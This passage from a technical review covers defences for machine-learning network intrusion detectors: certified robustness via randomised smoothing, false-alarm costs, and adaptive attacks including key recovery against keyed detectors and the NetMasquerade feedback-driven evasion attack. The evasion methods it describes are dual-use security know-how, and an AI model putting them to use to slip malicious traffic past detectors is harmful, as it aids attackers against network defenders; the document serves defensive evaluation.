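The flagging results for AMDS are hard to reconcile. Olukola and Rahimi report an average AUC of 0.942, and an AUC of 0.943 against the gradient sign method and one version of projected gradient descent. They set the threshold to flag 10% of unmanipulated records. At that threshold, a detector with an AUC of 0.943 must flag at least 43% of manipulated records. In the later robustness test, however, AMDS flagged only 2.4% and 1.8% of the records from these attacks. The shortcut in step 1 may be the reason, since a manipulated record that all the models confidently misclassify never receives a suspicion score.

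Unlike most of these studies, this one also attacks the defence itself. It uses two adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of AMDS, to cause a wrong verdict while lowering the suspicion score. They succeeded 2.1% and 4.2% of the time, but neither lowered the score, which may mean that their search methods were weak. The ordinary vote was 97.9% and 95.8% accurate against the two attacks, slightly better than AMDS at 96.1% and 94.4%, so the low success rates are no evidence that the added defence helped. Olukola and Rahimi caution that testing two attacks does not guarantee robustness, and that performance against unfamiliar kinds of attack is still unknown.

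### What to do with a flagged flow

Several of these systems "reject" a flagged record by withholding it from the intrusion detector. Refusing to answer makes sense for an image classifier, but a network intrusion detector usually reads a copy of the traffic, so refusing to classify a record does not stop the packets. If the system discards the record without alerting anyone, the attacker has evaded detection, just as if the model had classified the flow as benign. Rejection helps only if it also triggers an alarm or makes a firewall block the connection.

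Blocking is the fastest response, but it interrupts legitimate connections that the check wrongly flags. At MANDA's tested setting, that could be one in twenty legitimate connections. Blocking also shows a probing attacker which variants failed.

If the system raises an alert instead, the flag works like another member of an any-alarm ensemble. MANDA's manifold test is already close to this, since it compares the detector's classification with a second model's. The defender could limit new alerts to flows that the detector classifies as benign but the second check flags, because flows classified as malicious already raise an alarm. This would avoid duplicate alerts, but mistaken flags on benign flows would still add to the daily alarm load.

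An analyst can look at evidence that the flow record leaves out, such as the machine's history and its other connections. A "manipulated" label alone is little help with this. The analyst also needs the original verdict and the reason for the flag, such as a mismatch with neighbouring records or a failed byte count. AMDS partly meets this need by reporting a suspected attack type with its flag and a confidence value for each. Unlike the other flags, a failed consistency check probably points to a fault in the extraction software or in access to the records, so the analyst should examine those before the sender's traffic.

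## Proving how much padding, delay or injection a detector withstands

Tests show how a defence performs against the attacks that researchers tried, but an attacker can try others. Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof that no change up to a stated size alters a model's classification of a given flow. The proof holds regardless of how the attacker finds the change or how much they know about the model. Its practical value depends on whether the stated size is large enough to cover the padding, delay and extra packets that an attacker can realistically add.

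### What a certificate guarantees

For a detector g and a flow x, a certificate with radius R guarantees that

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R.

The certificate applies only to x. Another flow from the same attack needs its own certificate, which may have a smaller radius. The guarantee also depends on how ‖δ‖ measures size. Most smoothing methods use the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 10 bytes to each of four packets then counts as a change of 20 bytes, but it would count as 10 bytes under a norm that measures only the largest single change.

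A detector can certify a wrong verdict. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers interpret certificates, points out that a certificate's radius only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different verdict. If a detector misses an attack, its certificate guarantees that it will also miss slightly altered versions. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test flows that a detector both classifies correctly and certifies to at least a given radius.

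On a live network, the detector sees a flow only after the attacker has changed it. If the detector certifies a benign verdict with radius R, and the attacker's change was no larger than R, it would also have classified the original flow as benign. A benign verdict with a very small radius deserves more suspicion, because a small change to the flow could have produced that verdict.

### Randomised smoothing

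The usual way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied to image classifiers. It turns any model into a smoothed detector:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Return the most frequent verdict.
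4. Calculate the radius from how often that verdict won.

If p_A is the probability of the most frequent verdict and p_B that of the runner-up, the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose a detector reads packet sizes, σ is 100 bytes, and the detector classifies 95% of noisy copies as malicious and 5% as benign. The two inverse values are 1.645 and −1.645, so the radius is 50 × 3.29, or about 164 bytes. An attacker could add up to 164 bytes to one packet, or up to 52 bytes to each of 10 packets, without changing the verdict. The padding in the example flow, 50 bytes on each of 10 packets, has a Euclidean size of 158 bytes, which is just within the radius.

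The method works because padding shifts the distribution of noisy copies without changing its shape, and the shifted distribution still overlaps with the original. In the worst case, the share of copies with the winning verdict falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). A 95% share could fall to 74% after 100 bytes of change and to 50% after 164 bytes, where the verdict may flip.

More noise doesn't always give a larger radius, because it also makes the traffic harder to recognise. If doubling σ to 200 bytes lowered the winning share to 75%, the radius would shrink to 135 bytes.

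The defender can't measure p_A exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from a finite number of copies. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses 200 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 200 agree, the lower limit is only 96.6%, which caps the radius at 1.83σ. If fewer than about 123 agree, the method can't confirm a majority and the detector abstains. The operator then has to decide whether an abstention raises an alarm. At this confidence level, up to about 1,000 in a million flows may also receive invalid certificates.

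### Fitting the noise to traffic features

A single noise level suits images because every pixel has the same meaning and range. Traffic features have different units, and a model may tolerate large changes in one but not in another. Rescaling puts the features on a common scale but doesn't remove the difference in tolerance. With a single noise level, the defender has to keep the noise low enough for the most sensitive feature, which makes the certified changes to all the others smaller than they need to be.

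Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, give each feature its own noise level. In the simpler of their two versions, feature i receives noise with standard deviation wᵢ, and the certificate covers every change for which

√(Σ (δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose w is 200 bytes for the forward byte total and 0.5 seconds for the duration, and p_A is again 95%. The certificate then covers 329 extra bytes or 0.82 extra seconds, but not both together. Even adding 250 bytes and 0.6 seconds falls outside it, because the left side is 1.73 and the limit is 1.645. For the manipulated example flow, with 500 extra bytes and 0.9 extra seconds, the left side is 3.1.

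BARS learns the noise levels from training traffic in two stages. The first stage adjusts the levels relative to one another so that noisy copies land near the model's decision boundary, pulling misclassified copies back and pushing correctly classified ones outwards. The second stage raises all the levels together from zero until the average radius stops growing. The more general version also varies the shape of the noise distribution between features.

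Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three traffic analysis systems, including Kitsune and CADE, which looks for classes of traffic absent from its training data. BARS gave larger average radii than the methods they compared it with, and took 99% less time on average than methods that compute exact guarantees. Wang and colleagues also used BARS to reduce CADE's false alarms.

Two choices in BARS limit what these results show about evasion. First, its main measure averages the radius over all features. A model that doesn't use a feature will tolerate almost any noise on it, so that feature can raise the average without making evasion harder. Second, BARS doesn't certify flows that Kitsune or CADE classes as unfamiliar, on the grounds that they lie far from the decision boundary. Kitsune learns only from benign traffic and detects attacks because they are unfamiliar, so its certificates cover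 only benign verdicts and don't prove that a detected attack will stay detected. Distance from the boundary also gives little protection, since Han and colleagues' attack hid 99% of the botnet traffic that Kitsune had caught.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, also adapt the noise to intrusion detectors and consider accidental data corruption as well as evasion. They note that traffic records also differ from images in mixing numbers with non-numeric values such as the protocol. Gaussian noise has no natural meaning for the non-numeric values, because there is nothing halfway between TCP and UDP.

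### Adding noise only to features the attacker controls

Li's method adds noise only to the features that an attacker can set directly, such as forward packet counts and TCP flags. The detectors are LLaMA3 and Qwen3, large language models with 8 billion parameters each, which take a flow's features as text input. Smoothing worked poorly on models that had not been trained on noisy data. These models' certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 14% to 21% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 33% to 57% on HIKARI21. Li then added noisy copies of each flow to the training data, with σ = 0.25.

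The table shows the results for both models. The last column uses a radius of 0.05 × √k, which is large enough to cover a change of 0.05 in all k controllable features at once.

| Dataset | Controllable features | Accuracy of smoothed model | Certified accuracy, radius 0.05 | Certified accuracy, all features changed by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 of 25 | 79–82% | 68–76% | 55–69% |
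| HIKARI21 | 25 of 82 | 88–100% | 82–100% | 65–100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 70–83% | 69–76% | 65–66% |

Smoothing reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where an unsmoothed model reached about 84%. RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, required four noisy copies of each training flow instead of two. With two copies, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was only 4% to 10%.

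Li reports that adding noise only to controllable features raised certified accuracy by up to 72 percentage points over adding it to all features. However, the model in that comparison was trained only with noise on the controllable features. Against models trained with noise on all features, the advantage on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was 19 points for LLaMA3 and 4 for Qwen3. On HIKARI21, LLaMA3 did better with noise on all features, at 99% against 82%, and that certificate covers more kinds of change. Li also certified the models trained with noise on all features by adding noise to random sets of features. These sets did about as well as the controllable ones, averaging 72% and 70%. Training with the right noise therefore seems to matter more than which features receive it.

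The certified changes are also hard to convert into packets. Li describes two ways of scaling the features, so 0.05 could mean 5% of a feature's range or a twentieth of its standard deviation. If the standard deviation of forward bytes is 1,000, as in an earlier example, scaling by standard deviation gives 50 bytes in total, a tenth of the padding in the example flow. If features are scaled by range, setting a TCP flag is a change of 1. At σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed 0.46, so no certificate covers an attacker who sets even one flag. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within the radius, though Li treats the certificate as conservative for flags because an attacker who does can't flip one.

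The certificate also assumes that all other features stay fixed. In Verkerken and colleagues' password-guessing experiment, the number of backward packets rose by 155% when the attacker changed one setting, so such a certificate would not have applied.

The method is slow because it runs the model 220 times on each flow, 20 times to find the most common verdict and 200 to estimate how often it occurs. Li's tests took one to two hours per model and dataset on one large graphics processor, or roughly 7 to 20 seconds per flow at each noise level. Li concludes that this is too slow for real-time use. Smaller models would be much faster, but they would still have to classify every flow many times.

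### Covering inserted packets

A guarantee based on adding Gaussian noise to packet sizes or delays doesn't cover inserted packets, because insertion changes the number of values in the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) handles a similar problem in program files. It splits a file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately, and takes the most frequent verdict. Inserted content can affect only a limited number of chunks, so it can't overturn a verdict with a large enough lead. This method is difficult to apply to flows because, if each chunk held a fixed number of packets, one packet inserted near the start would shift all the later packets and change every chunk after it.

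*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first certificate for traffic that covers padding, delay and inserted packets together. Its smoothing step imitates all three when it generates the random copies. A simplified scheme shows how one vote can cover altered packets as well as inserted ones.

Suppose each copy keeps every packet with a probability of 10%, and adds Gaussian noise to the sizes of the packets it keeps. If the attacker inserts m packets, a copy leaves all of them out with probability 0.9^m. Such a copy is no different from one made without the insertion. The winning verdict therefore keeps at least this share of the vote:

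0.9^m × Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Here δ is the padding on the original packets, and the verdict is safe as long as the result is above 50%. With p_A at 95% and no padding, the result is at least 50.5% for six inserted packets and 45.4% for seven, so the certificate covers up to six. With σ at 100 bytes, inserting three packets reduces the covered padding from 164 to 116 bytes.

The drawback is that each copy of the 18-packet example flow keeps fewer than two packets on average, and the model has to recognise the attack from those. The server's replies to inserted packets also count as insertions, so three inserted packets that each trigger an acknowledgement would use up the whole allowance of six.

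Yan and colleagues tested CertTA with six models, two datasets and three attacks that combine different kinds of change. The models' inputs ranged from flow statistics to raw bytes. CertTA gave stronger guarantees than ordinary smoothing, BARS and RS-Del. They also report "very minimal performance reductions on clean traffic". Repeating all their experiments could take several weeks on a server like theirs, with three graphics processors, while demonstrating the main result with one model and one dataset takes about six hours. These times are mostly for training and testing, so they don't show how long a deployed system would need per flow. Yan and colleagues also pair CertTA with anomaly detectors, which are meant to catch manipulations too large for the certificate to cover.

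### Verifying written rules

A certificate covers the space around a recorded flow. A defender can instead specify how the detector should treat a whole category of traffic and check that it always does. For example, a rule might require the detector to label as malicious any flow to a login server that has many short forward packets and very small gaps between packets, whatever its other features are. Flood calls such rules global specifications, as opposed to local ones about the surroundings of a single flow.

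In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, Flood (2025) writes domain knowledge as formal specifications and uses adversarial training to make neural networks follow them. A verification program then tries to prove that the trained network meets each specification for every possible input. If the network violates one, the program can return a counterexample, which Flood uses to generate manipulated traffic that could really be sent. The method improved accuracy by more than 35% on datasets not used for training.

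Flood compares the method with BARS and concludes that certification "fails in likely settings". This may be because BARS learns its noise levels from training flows and assumes that later flows follow the same distribution. On another network, the same attack may have different packet sizes and timing. Any certificate would still be mathematically valid, but the noise would suit the traffic less well, which could shrink the radius or make the detector abstain. Worse, the model might misclassify the attack, and certifying a wrong verdict doesn't help. A global rule covers the attack on both networks if both versions fit its description.

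Wang and colleagues prefer local certificates because verification of global rules ends before deployment, so it can't show an operator how close a particular live flow is to the decision boundary. The two methods check different things, and a defender could use both. A proof based on a global rule is only as good as the rule. If the rule is too narrow, it leaves out variants of the attack, and if it is too broad, it forces the detector to raise alarms on legitimate traffic. Exact verification also becomes slow for large models, which favours the small, simple networks that Flood recommends.

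### Certified sizes and affordable changes

The table lists several changes to the example flow and the noise needed to certify the detector against each one. The noise levels are calculated for a detector that reads packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and that still classifies 95% of noisy copies as malicious. The second row is the padding from the earlier PANTS example, and the third uses the largest fixed padding in Manocchia's tests.

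| Change | Euclidean size | Noise needed (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bytes on each of 10 packets | 158 bytes | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 bytes on each of 2 packets | 1,414 bytes | 860 bytes |
| 1,024 bytes on each of 10 packets | 3,238 bytes | 1,969 bytes |
| 0.1 s in each of 9 gaps | 0.3 s | 0.18 s |
| 10 s in one gap | 10 s | 6.1 s |

The original packets are 100 bytes long, and the gaps between them are 0.22 seconds. Noise of 96 bytes heavily blurs the packet sizes, and noise of 860 bytes makes them almost meaningless. Many attackers could still make the larger changes. Padding all ten packets by 1,024 bytes adds only about 10 kilobytes to the flow, and a slow botnet client can easily wait ten seconds. Flooding attackers can make only much smaller changes, so a modest certificate is more useful against them.

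A detector can keep 95% of the vote under such heavy noise only if it barely relies on packet sizes and gaps. In that case, the defender could remove those features, as in feature selection, and run the detector only once per flow. Certification is more useful for features that help detect attacks and that the attacker can change only slightly without making the attack less effective.

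## What the defences cost in false alarms

A defence can catch more manipulated attacks simply by making the detector raise more alarms, and someone has to check those alarms. Almost all network traffic is benign, so even a small rise in the false-positive rate can add thousands of alarms a day. Attack success rates, accuracy and F1 scores largely hide these extra alarms.

### Rare attacks and small error rates

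The classic analysis is by Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it looks for is. If b is the share of traffic that is malicious, d the detection rate and a the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

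b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × a)

When intrusions are very rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Axelsson imagines a small installation that logs a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 67% of alarms are real. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less: at the lower false-positive rate, 58% of alarms are still real when the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

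### The false-positive rates behind the scores

elShehaby and Matrawy report precision and recall for their feature selection and masking. The false-positive rate follows from these if we know the share of attacks in the data. By the counts in Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, UNSW-NB15 has 2,218,764 benign records and 321,283 attacks, so about 126 of every 1,000 records are attacks.

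The undefended neural network has a recall of 0.9991, so it catches 125.89 of those 126. Its precision is 0.9158, so it raises 137.46 alarms in total, of which 11.57 are false. Dividing these false alarms by the 874 benign records gives a false-positive rate of 1.32%.

The rates and alarm counts in the table are derived this way, assuming that the test data had the same mix as the whole dataset and that the network carries 10 million benign flows a day.

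| Model | Features | Precision | False-positive rate (derived) | False alarms a day (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | All | 0.9158 | 1.32% | 132,000 |
| Neural network | Low-score only | 0.9129 | 1.38% | 138,000 |
| Neural network | Masked only in use | 0.9018 | 1.57% | 157,000 |
| Random forest | All | 0.9251 | 1.17% | 117,000 |
| Random forest | Low-score only | 0.9216 | 1.22% | 122,000 |
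| Random forest | Masked only in use | 0.8883 | 1.81% | 181,000 |

Retraining on low-score features adds about 5,000 false alarms a day to either model. Masking a random forest that is already in use adds about 65,000, a 55% increase, although its F1 score barely falls.

Attacks make up a far smaller share of traffic on real networks than in UNSW-NB15. With one attack per 10,000 flows, the same traffic would contain about 1,000 attacks. The undefended detector would catch 999 of them and raise 132,000 false alarms, so only 0.75% of its alarms would be real. Most of the false alarms would therefore occur even without a defence.

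On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the detectors raise far fewer false alarms, but masking has a larger relative effect. The reported scores imply that about 6% of the test flows were attacks. Masking the neural network in use lowered its F1 score from 0.9997 to 0.984. The derived false-positive rate rose from 0.002% to 0.21%, or from about 200 false alarms a day to 21,000.

### When masking also loses attacks

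Masking only during use can also make a detector miss more malicious traffic. On the botnet captures, the support vector machine missed 3 of every 1,000 malicious flows before masking and 694 afterwards.

Its false-positive rate also rose, from 0.54% before masking to 1.6% afterwards, assuming that one in six flows in this test was malicious, as the reported scores suggest. The random forest still caught every attack, but its false-positive rate rose from zero to 1.9%.

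elShehaby and Matrawy's adjustments to repair the support vector machine brought its F1 scores to 0.82 for malicious traffic and 0.96 for benign traffic. With one malicious flow in six, those scores imply a false-positive rate of roughly 3% to 8%. The repair recovered most of the lost detections, but at that rate 10 million benign flows would produce at least 300,000 false alarms.

### What the other defences report

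The next table converts rates from earlier studies into false alarms per 10 million benign flows. The ensemble's two rates are calculated from its precision.

| Defence | False-positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Three neural networks, any-alarm rule | about 0.7% | 70,000 |
| The same, with adversarial training | about 1.1% | 110,000 |
| A2PM adversarial training, CIC-IDS2017 | under 0.4% (about 3% before) | under 40,000 (300,000 before) |
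| MANDA's manifold test, NSL-KDD | 5% | 500,000 |
| Full MANDA, CIC-IDS2017 | 2.5–7.0% | 250,000–700,000 |
| AMDS | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Adversarial-example detectors raise the most false alarms, and their flags add to the intrusion detector's own alarms. MANDA's manifold test caught up to 98.4% of manipulated records at a 5% false-positive rate. If a network had 1,000 attacks a day and the attacker manipulated all of them, about 984 of the 501,000 daily flags would be correct, or 0.2%. These figures are approximate because MANDA's unmanipulated test records included ordinary attacks as well as benign traffic.

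A2PM training is the only defence in the table that lowered the false-positive rate, but it also made detectors miss more unmanipulated attacks.

For several other defences, the published measures don't show how many false alarms were added. Han and colleagues report that none of their defences changed the F1 score by more than 5%. That doesn't rule out a large increase in false alarms, because the random forest above raised 55% more of them while losing only 2% of its F1 score. LARAR's main results are accuracies, and studies of certification concentrate on certified accuracy or radius. elShehaby and Matrawy give only attack success rates for their adversarially trained models, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more traffic of every kind.

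### Test sets with too little benign traffic

Precision depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the detector. The undefended neural network has a precision of 91.6% on UNSW-NB15. Its precision would be 98.7% on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, and 0.75% on one with one attack per 10,000 flows. Its accuracy would be about 99% in all three cases.

In a cross-dataset experiment, Campos reduced class imbalance by cutting the benign flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from about 13.5 million to 2 million, fewer than the 2.7 million attack flows. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 then had a precision of 89.7% on this set and caught 68.3% of attacks. Its false-positive rate, calculated from the class counts, works out to about 11%. At that rate, its precision with all 13.5 million benign flows would have been about 56%. A boosted-tree model in the same test had a derived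 false-positive rate of 0.13% but caught 23.5% of attacks.

Results also depend on how researchers split the data. One attack campaign can produce thousands of similar flows, and a random split puts some of them in both the training and the test data. When Campos held out whole campaigns, or whole days where the data did not identify campaigns, the best F1 score for separating attacks from benign traffic on CIC-IDS2017 fell from above 0.99 to 0.596. Performance fell less on UNSW-NB15, where a random forest had a balanced accuracy of 99.3%. Its false-positive rate was therefore at most 1.4%, in line with the derived rates above.

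### What analysts can handle

Organisations usually send alarms to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which ones to investigate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from a nine-person centre at a US supercomputing facility. The centre's rules produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were linked to successful attacks. A router handles some of the alerts automatically by blocking the addresses involved. The undefended neural network alone would produce about as many alarms as this centre received on its busiest days.

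Many of those alerts were correct but needed no response. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% matched a real security event that had a legitimate explanation. Public datasets label traffic only as malicious or benign, so a low false-positive rate on them doesn't guarantee a manageable workload. The network alerts also could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

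*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured how false alarms affect the people who review them. The researchers analysed results from 51 volunteers recruited at a university, each of whom judged about 50 simulated login alarms. Half the alarms were false in one group and 86% in the other. Both groups recognised true alarms about equally well, but the median share of escalations that were correct was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second, which also took 40% longer. The experiment lasted under an hour and both shares of false alarms were far below 99%, so it probably understates the effect of long shifts with almost no real attacks.

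The second group spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm. At that speed, reviewing the undefended network's 133,000 daily alarms would take about 790 hours, or roughly 100 eight-hour shifts. The extra alarms from masking the random forest would take another 48 shifts. Real investigations often take longer than these simple judgements, although analysts can save time by grouping alarms that concern the same machine.

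Ranking alarms helps analysts find the important ones sooner. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored alarms by severity, rarity, regularity, and the number and variety of other alarms nearby. Across eight datasets, the average AUC (the chance that a true alarm ranks above a false one) was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. If the ranking worked equally well on the undefended network's alarms, a true alarm would still have about 10,600 false ones above it on average, down from 37,000 with severity alone.

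*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of alert screening and finds that only a small subset involved trials in production or in the field. It recommends measuring how much a filter shortens the alert queue at a fixed rate of missed attacks, and judging a ranking against the number of alerts analysts can review in a day.

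### Benign traffic from another source

A detector's false-positive rate can change greatly when the benign traffic changes. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) presents a system for organisations with few resources. Its fast detector wrongly flagged 2 of 12,077 benign events (0.017%) in a botnet capture. On a separate capture of benign traffic, the rate was 6.61%, almost 400 times as high. At these rates, 10 million benign flows would produce about 1,700 false alarms in the first case and 661,000 in the second.

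A second model reduced false positives about 500-fold. However, in the botnet capture it rated only 12 events as high-confidence attacks, while the fast detector caught 646. Raising alarms only for events with a high-confidence rating might therefore lose most of the detections. Both tests used replayed recordings, so the rates on live traffic could differ.

Labelling errors can have the opposite effect and make a detector look worse than it is. *Peek Inside the Closed World* (2019), a study of flooding attacks on cloud services, examined 2,556 apparent false positives among 696,000 flows labelled benign. By the rules of the provider's defence system, 2,446 were real attacks. Only 28 were likely to be genuine false positives, which lowers the false-positive rate from 0.37% to 0.004%. Researchers therefore need to check a sample of the false alarms by hand before comparing defences at very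 low false-positive rates.

### Comparing defences at a fixed false-positive rate

A fair comparison sets every detector to the same low false-positive rate and measures how many manipulated attacks each still catches. Hashemi and Keller came close to this in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020). Their detector, RePO, learns to reconstruct benign traffic from records with about 75% of the values hidden at random, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor.

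The RePO paper first fixed the false-positive rate at 1%, citing Axelsson. Averaged over the types of attack, the best version of RePO caught 34.8% when it classified packets and 25.5% when it classified flows. For the tests with manipulated traffic, the paper raised the rate to 10% because the rival detectors caught too few attacks at 1% for a useful comparison. RePO then caught 62.1% with packets and 47.0% with flows, more than its rivals. On 10 million benign flows, a rate of 10% means a million false alarms, and even 1% means 100,000. The results show that RePO was harder to evade than the other detectors at a false-positive rate few operators could use.

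A defender can instead begin with the number of alarms that analysts are able to review. Suppose that number is 500 a day and the network carries 10 million benign flows. The false-positive rate must then be at most 0.005%, about 260 times lower than the undefended neural network's. The comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Set each detector's threshold on benign traffic from the defender's own network, recorded after the training data.
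2. Count the alarms from all parts of the defence together, including flags for manipulation and any abstentions that an analyst must review.
3. Check the false-positive rate on a later recording, because it may have drifted.
4. Run attacks that still work, with and without manipulation, and report the share of all of them that each detector catches.

The test needs a lot of benign traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, a sample of 20,000 benign flows would produce one false alarm on average, which is too few to tell a good detector from a bad one. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, the defender would need about 60,000 independent benign flows to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.005%. Flows from the same machine tend to resemble one another, so the sample should be much larger and cover many machines and several days.

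## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that took no account of the defence. A defence can stop every attack in such a static test and still fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and sets out to defeat it.

Researchers usually justify assuming that the attacker knows the defence with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except a secret key. Attackers can read the paper that proposed a defence or buy the product that contains it. They can also adapt without knowing what the defence is, by learning from which of their attempts succeed.

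### What a fair test requires

The attacker's task differs between the families of defence, so each family needs its own test:

- Against feature selection, the attacker has to move the features that remain in the model. The feature-space tests of the Perturb-ability Score, in the section on choosing features, mostly edited features that the defence had masked.
- Against adversarial training, the manipulations have to lie outside the training set. Among the methods in the section on training with manipulated traffic, PANTS came closest to this, because Jin and Apostolaki also tested their models with other tools and with attackers who had larger allowances.
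- Against an ensemble, one manipulation has to fool enough members at once to change the combined verdict. The tests of AR-NIDS, in the section on combining detectors, used records that Alatawi had generated on a single substitute network.
- Against an adversarial-example detector, the same flow has to get a benign verdict and also avoid the flag. The adaptive attack on MANDA, in the section on flagging manipulated traffic, targeted only one of its two tests.
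- Against a certificate, no attack within the certified size can succeed, so the test needs larger changes. Yan and colleagues pair CertTA, in the section on proofs, with anomaly detectors for that case, and the attacker then has to evade those as well.

When an intrusion detector is paired with a second check for manipulation, an attacker's separate success rates against them don't show how many attacks evade both. If 70 of 100 manipulated attacks evade the detector and 60 evade the check, anywhere from 30 to 60 could evade both. An attacker who knows about the two defences will look for manipulations that evade both, so a study has to search for those and count them directly.

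A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but an attack may fail simply because it is poor. The two adaptive attacks on AMDS, for example, were meant to lower the suspicion score but failed to do so.

### Secret keys in payload detectors

A defender who accepts Kerckhoffs's principle can try to make the detector's security depend on a secret key. Two early detectors did this. Both inspected packet contents rather than flow statistics and learned what normal content looks like.

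*Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo) models normal content as a collection of short byte sequences and raises an alarm when a packet contains too many unfamiliar ones. An attacker who knows this can imitate normal content. The paper suggests using a secret random mask to determine how the detector processes each packet, so that the attacker cannot tell which imitation will work.

*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014), by Pastrana and colleagues, showed that an attacker could recover the mask by sending the system inputs of their choice for a short time. Knowing the mask made the detector easier to evade than one with no randomisation. The paper also discusses a simple countermeasure to the attack.

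The second system, KIDS (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010), made more of the detector depend on the secret key, which affects both the learned model and the anomaly score. In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015), Tapiador and colleagues recovered the key with a small number of queries in two different settings. They concluded that KIDS did not have the security properties its designers had claimed.

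Both attacks needed feedback from the detector. They show that a secret can leak through the detector's verdicts if it stays the same from packet to packet. They don't show that a secret is useless against an attacker who never sees those verdicts. A secret feature set has the same weakness, and it protected Kitsune poorly against botnet traffic even when the attacker got no feedback.

### The record in image recognition

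Researchers have tested defences against attackers who know how they work more often in image recognition than in network intrusion detection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images and bypassed all of them. Each method relied on a property that seemed to separate manipulated images from ordinary ones, but the property was specific to the attacks its developers had used. An attacker who knew the method could search for images that fooled the classifier and lacked that property.

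Three years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The defences' developers had already tried to evaluate them against adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. Some targeted the wrong part of the defence, and others used search methods that the defence happened to obstruct. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues designed one for each.

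The same reasoning applies to network traffic. For example, Debicha's three-network defence learned to recognise one algorithm's manipulations, some of which contained fractions of a byte. Carlini and Wagner found that attackers could avoid this kind of property. A developer's own adaptive test also deserves some suspicion in either field.

The success rates of attacks on image classifiers do not apply to network traffic, because real traffic limits an attacker in ways that images do not. However much attackers know about the defence, they cannot make some changes, such as getting a distant server to complete a connection faster than packets can travel, and a defence can rely on these limits.

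In another respect, the network attacker has more freedom than an attacker altering images. Image researchers normally restrict changes to those too small for a person to notice. Nobody checks whether a flow record resembles the original, so the network attacker can change it a great deal as long as the attack still works.

### Learning from blocked traffic

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (NDSS security conference, 2026) describes NetMasquerade, an attack that adapts through feedback. The attacker knows nothing about the detector's model, features or training data. But the detector drops flows it considers malicious, so the attacker can send a harmless probe with the same packet sizes and timing as the attack traffic and see whether it gets through. NetMasquerade combines this feedback with a model of ordinary internet traffic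 to decide which packets to alter or add, in at most ten steps per flow.

The researchers tested NetMasquerade on six detection systems with 12 kinds of recorded attack. One of the six, Whisper, analyses the frequency patterns in a sequence of packets and was designed to resist evasion. The table compares NetMasquerade with two methods that make random changes in the same number of steps. The figures are average attack success rates, calculated as a share of all malicious flows.

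| Detector | Random delays | Random delays and added packets | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 10.9% | 52.2% | 98.8% |
| FlowLens | 18.0% | 52.9% | 97.2% |
| NetBeacon | 19.4% | 39.2% | 98.1% |
| Recurrent network | 12.6% | 44.9% | 97.8% |
| Flow features with a neural network | 22.2% | 50.3% | 96.3% |
| Kitsune | 11.7% | 41.6% | 91.8% |

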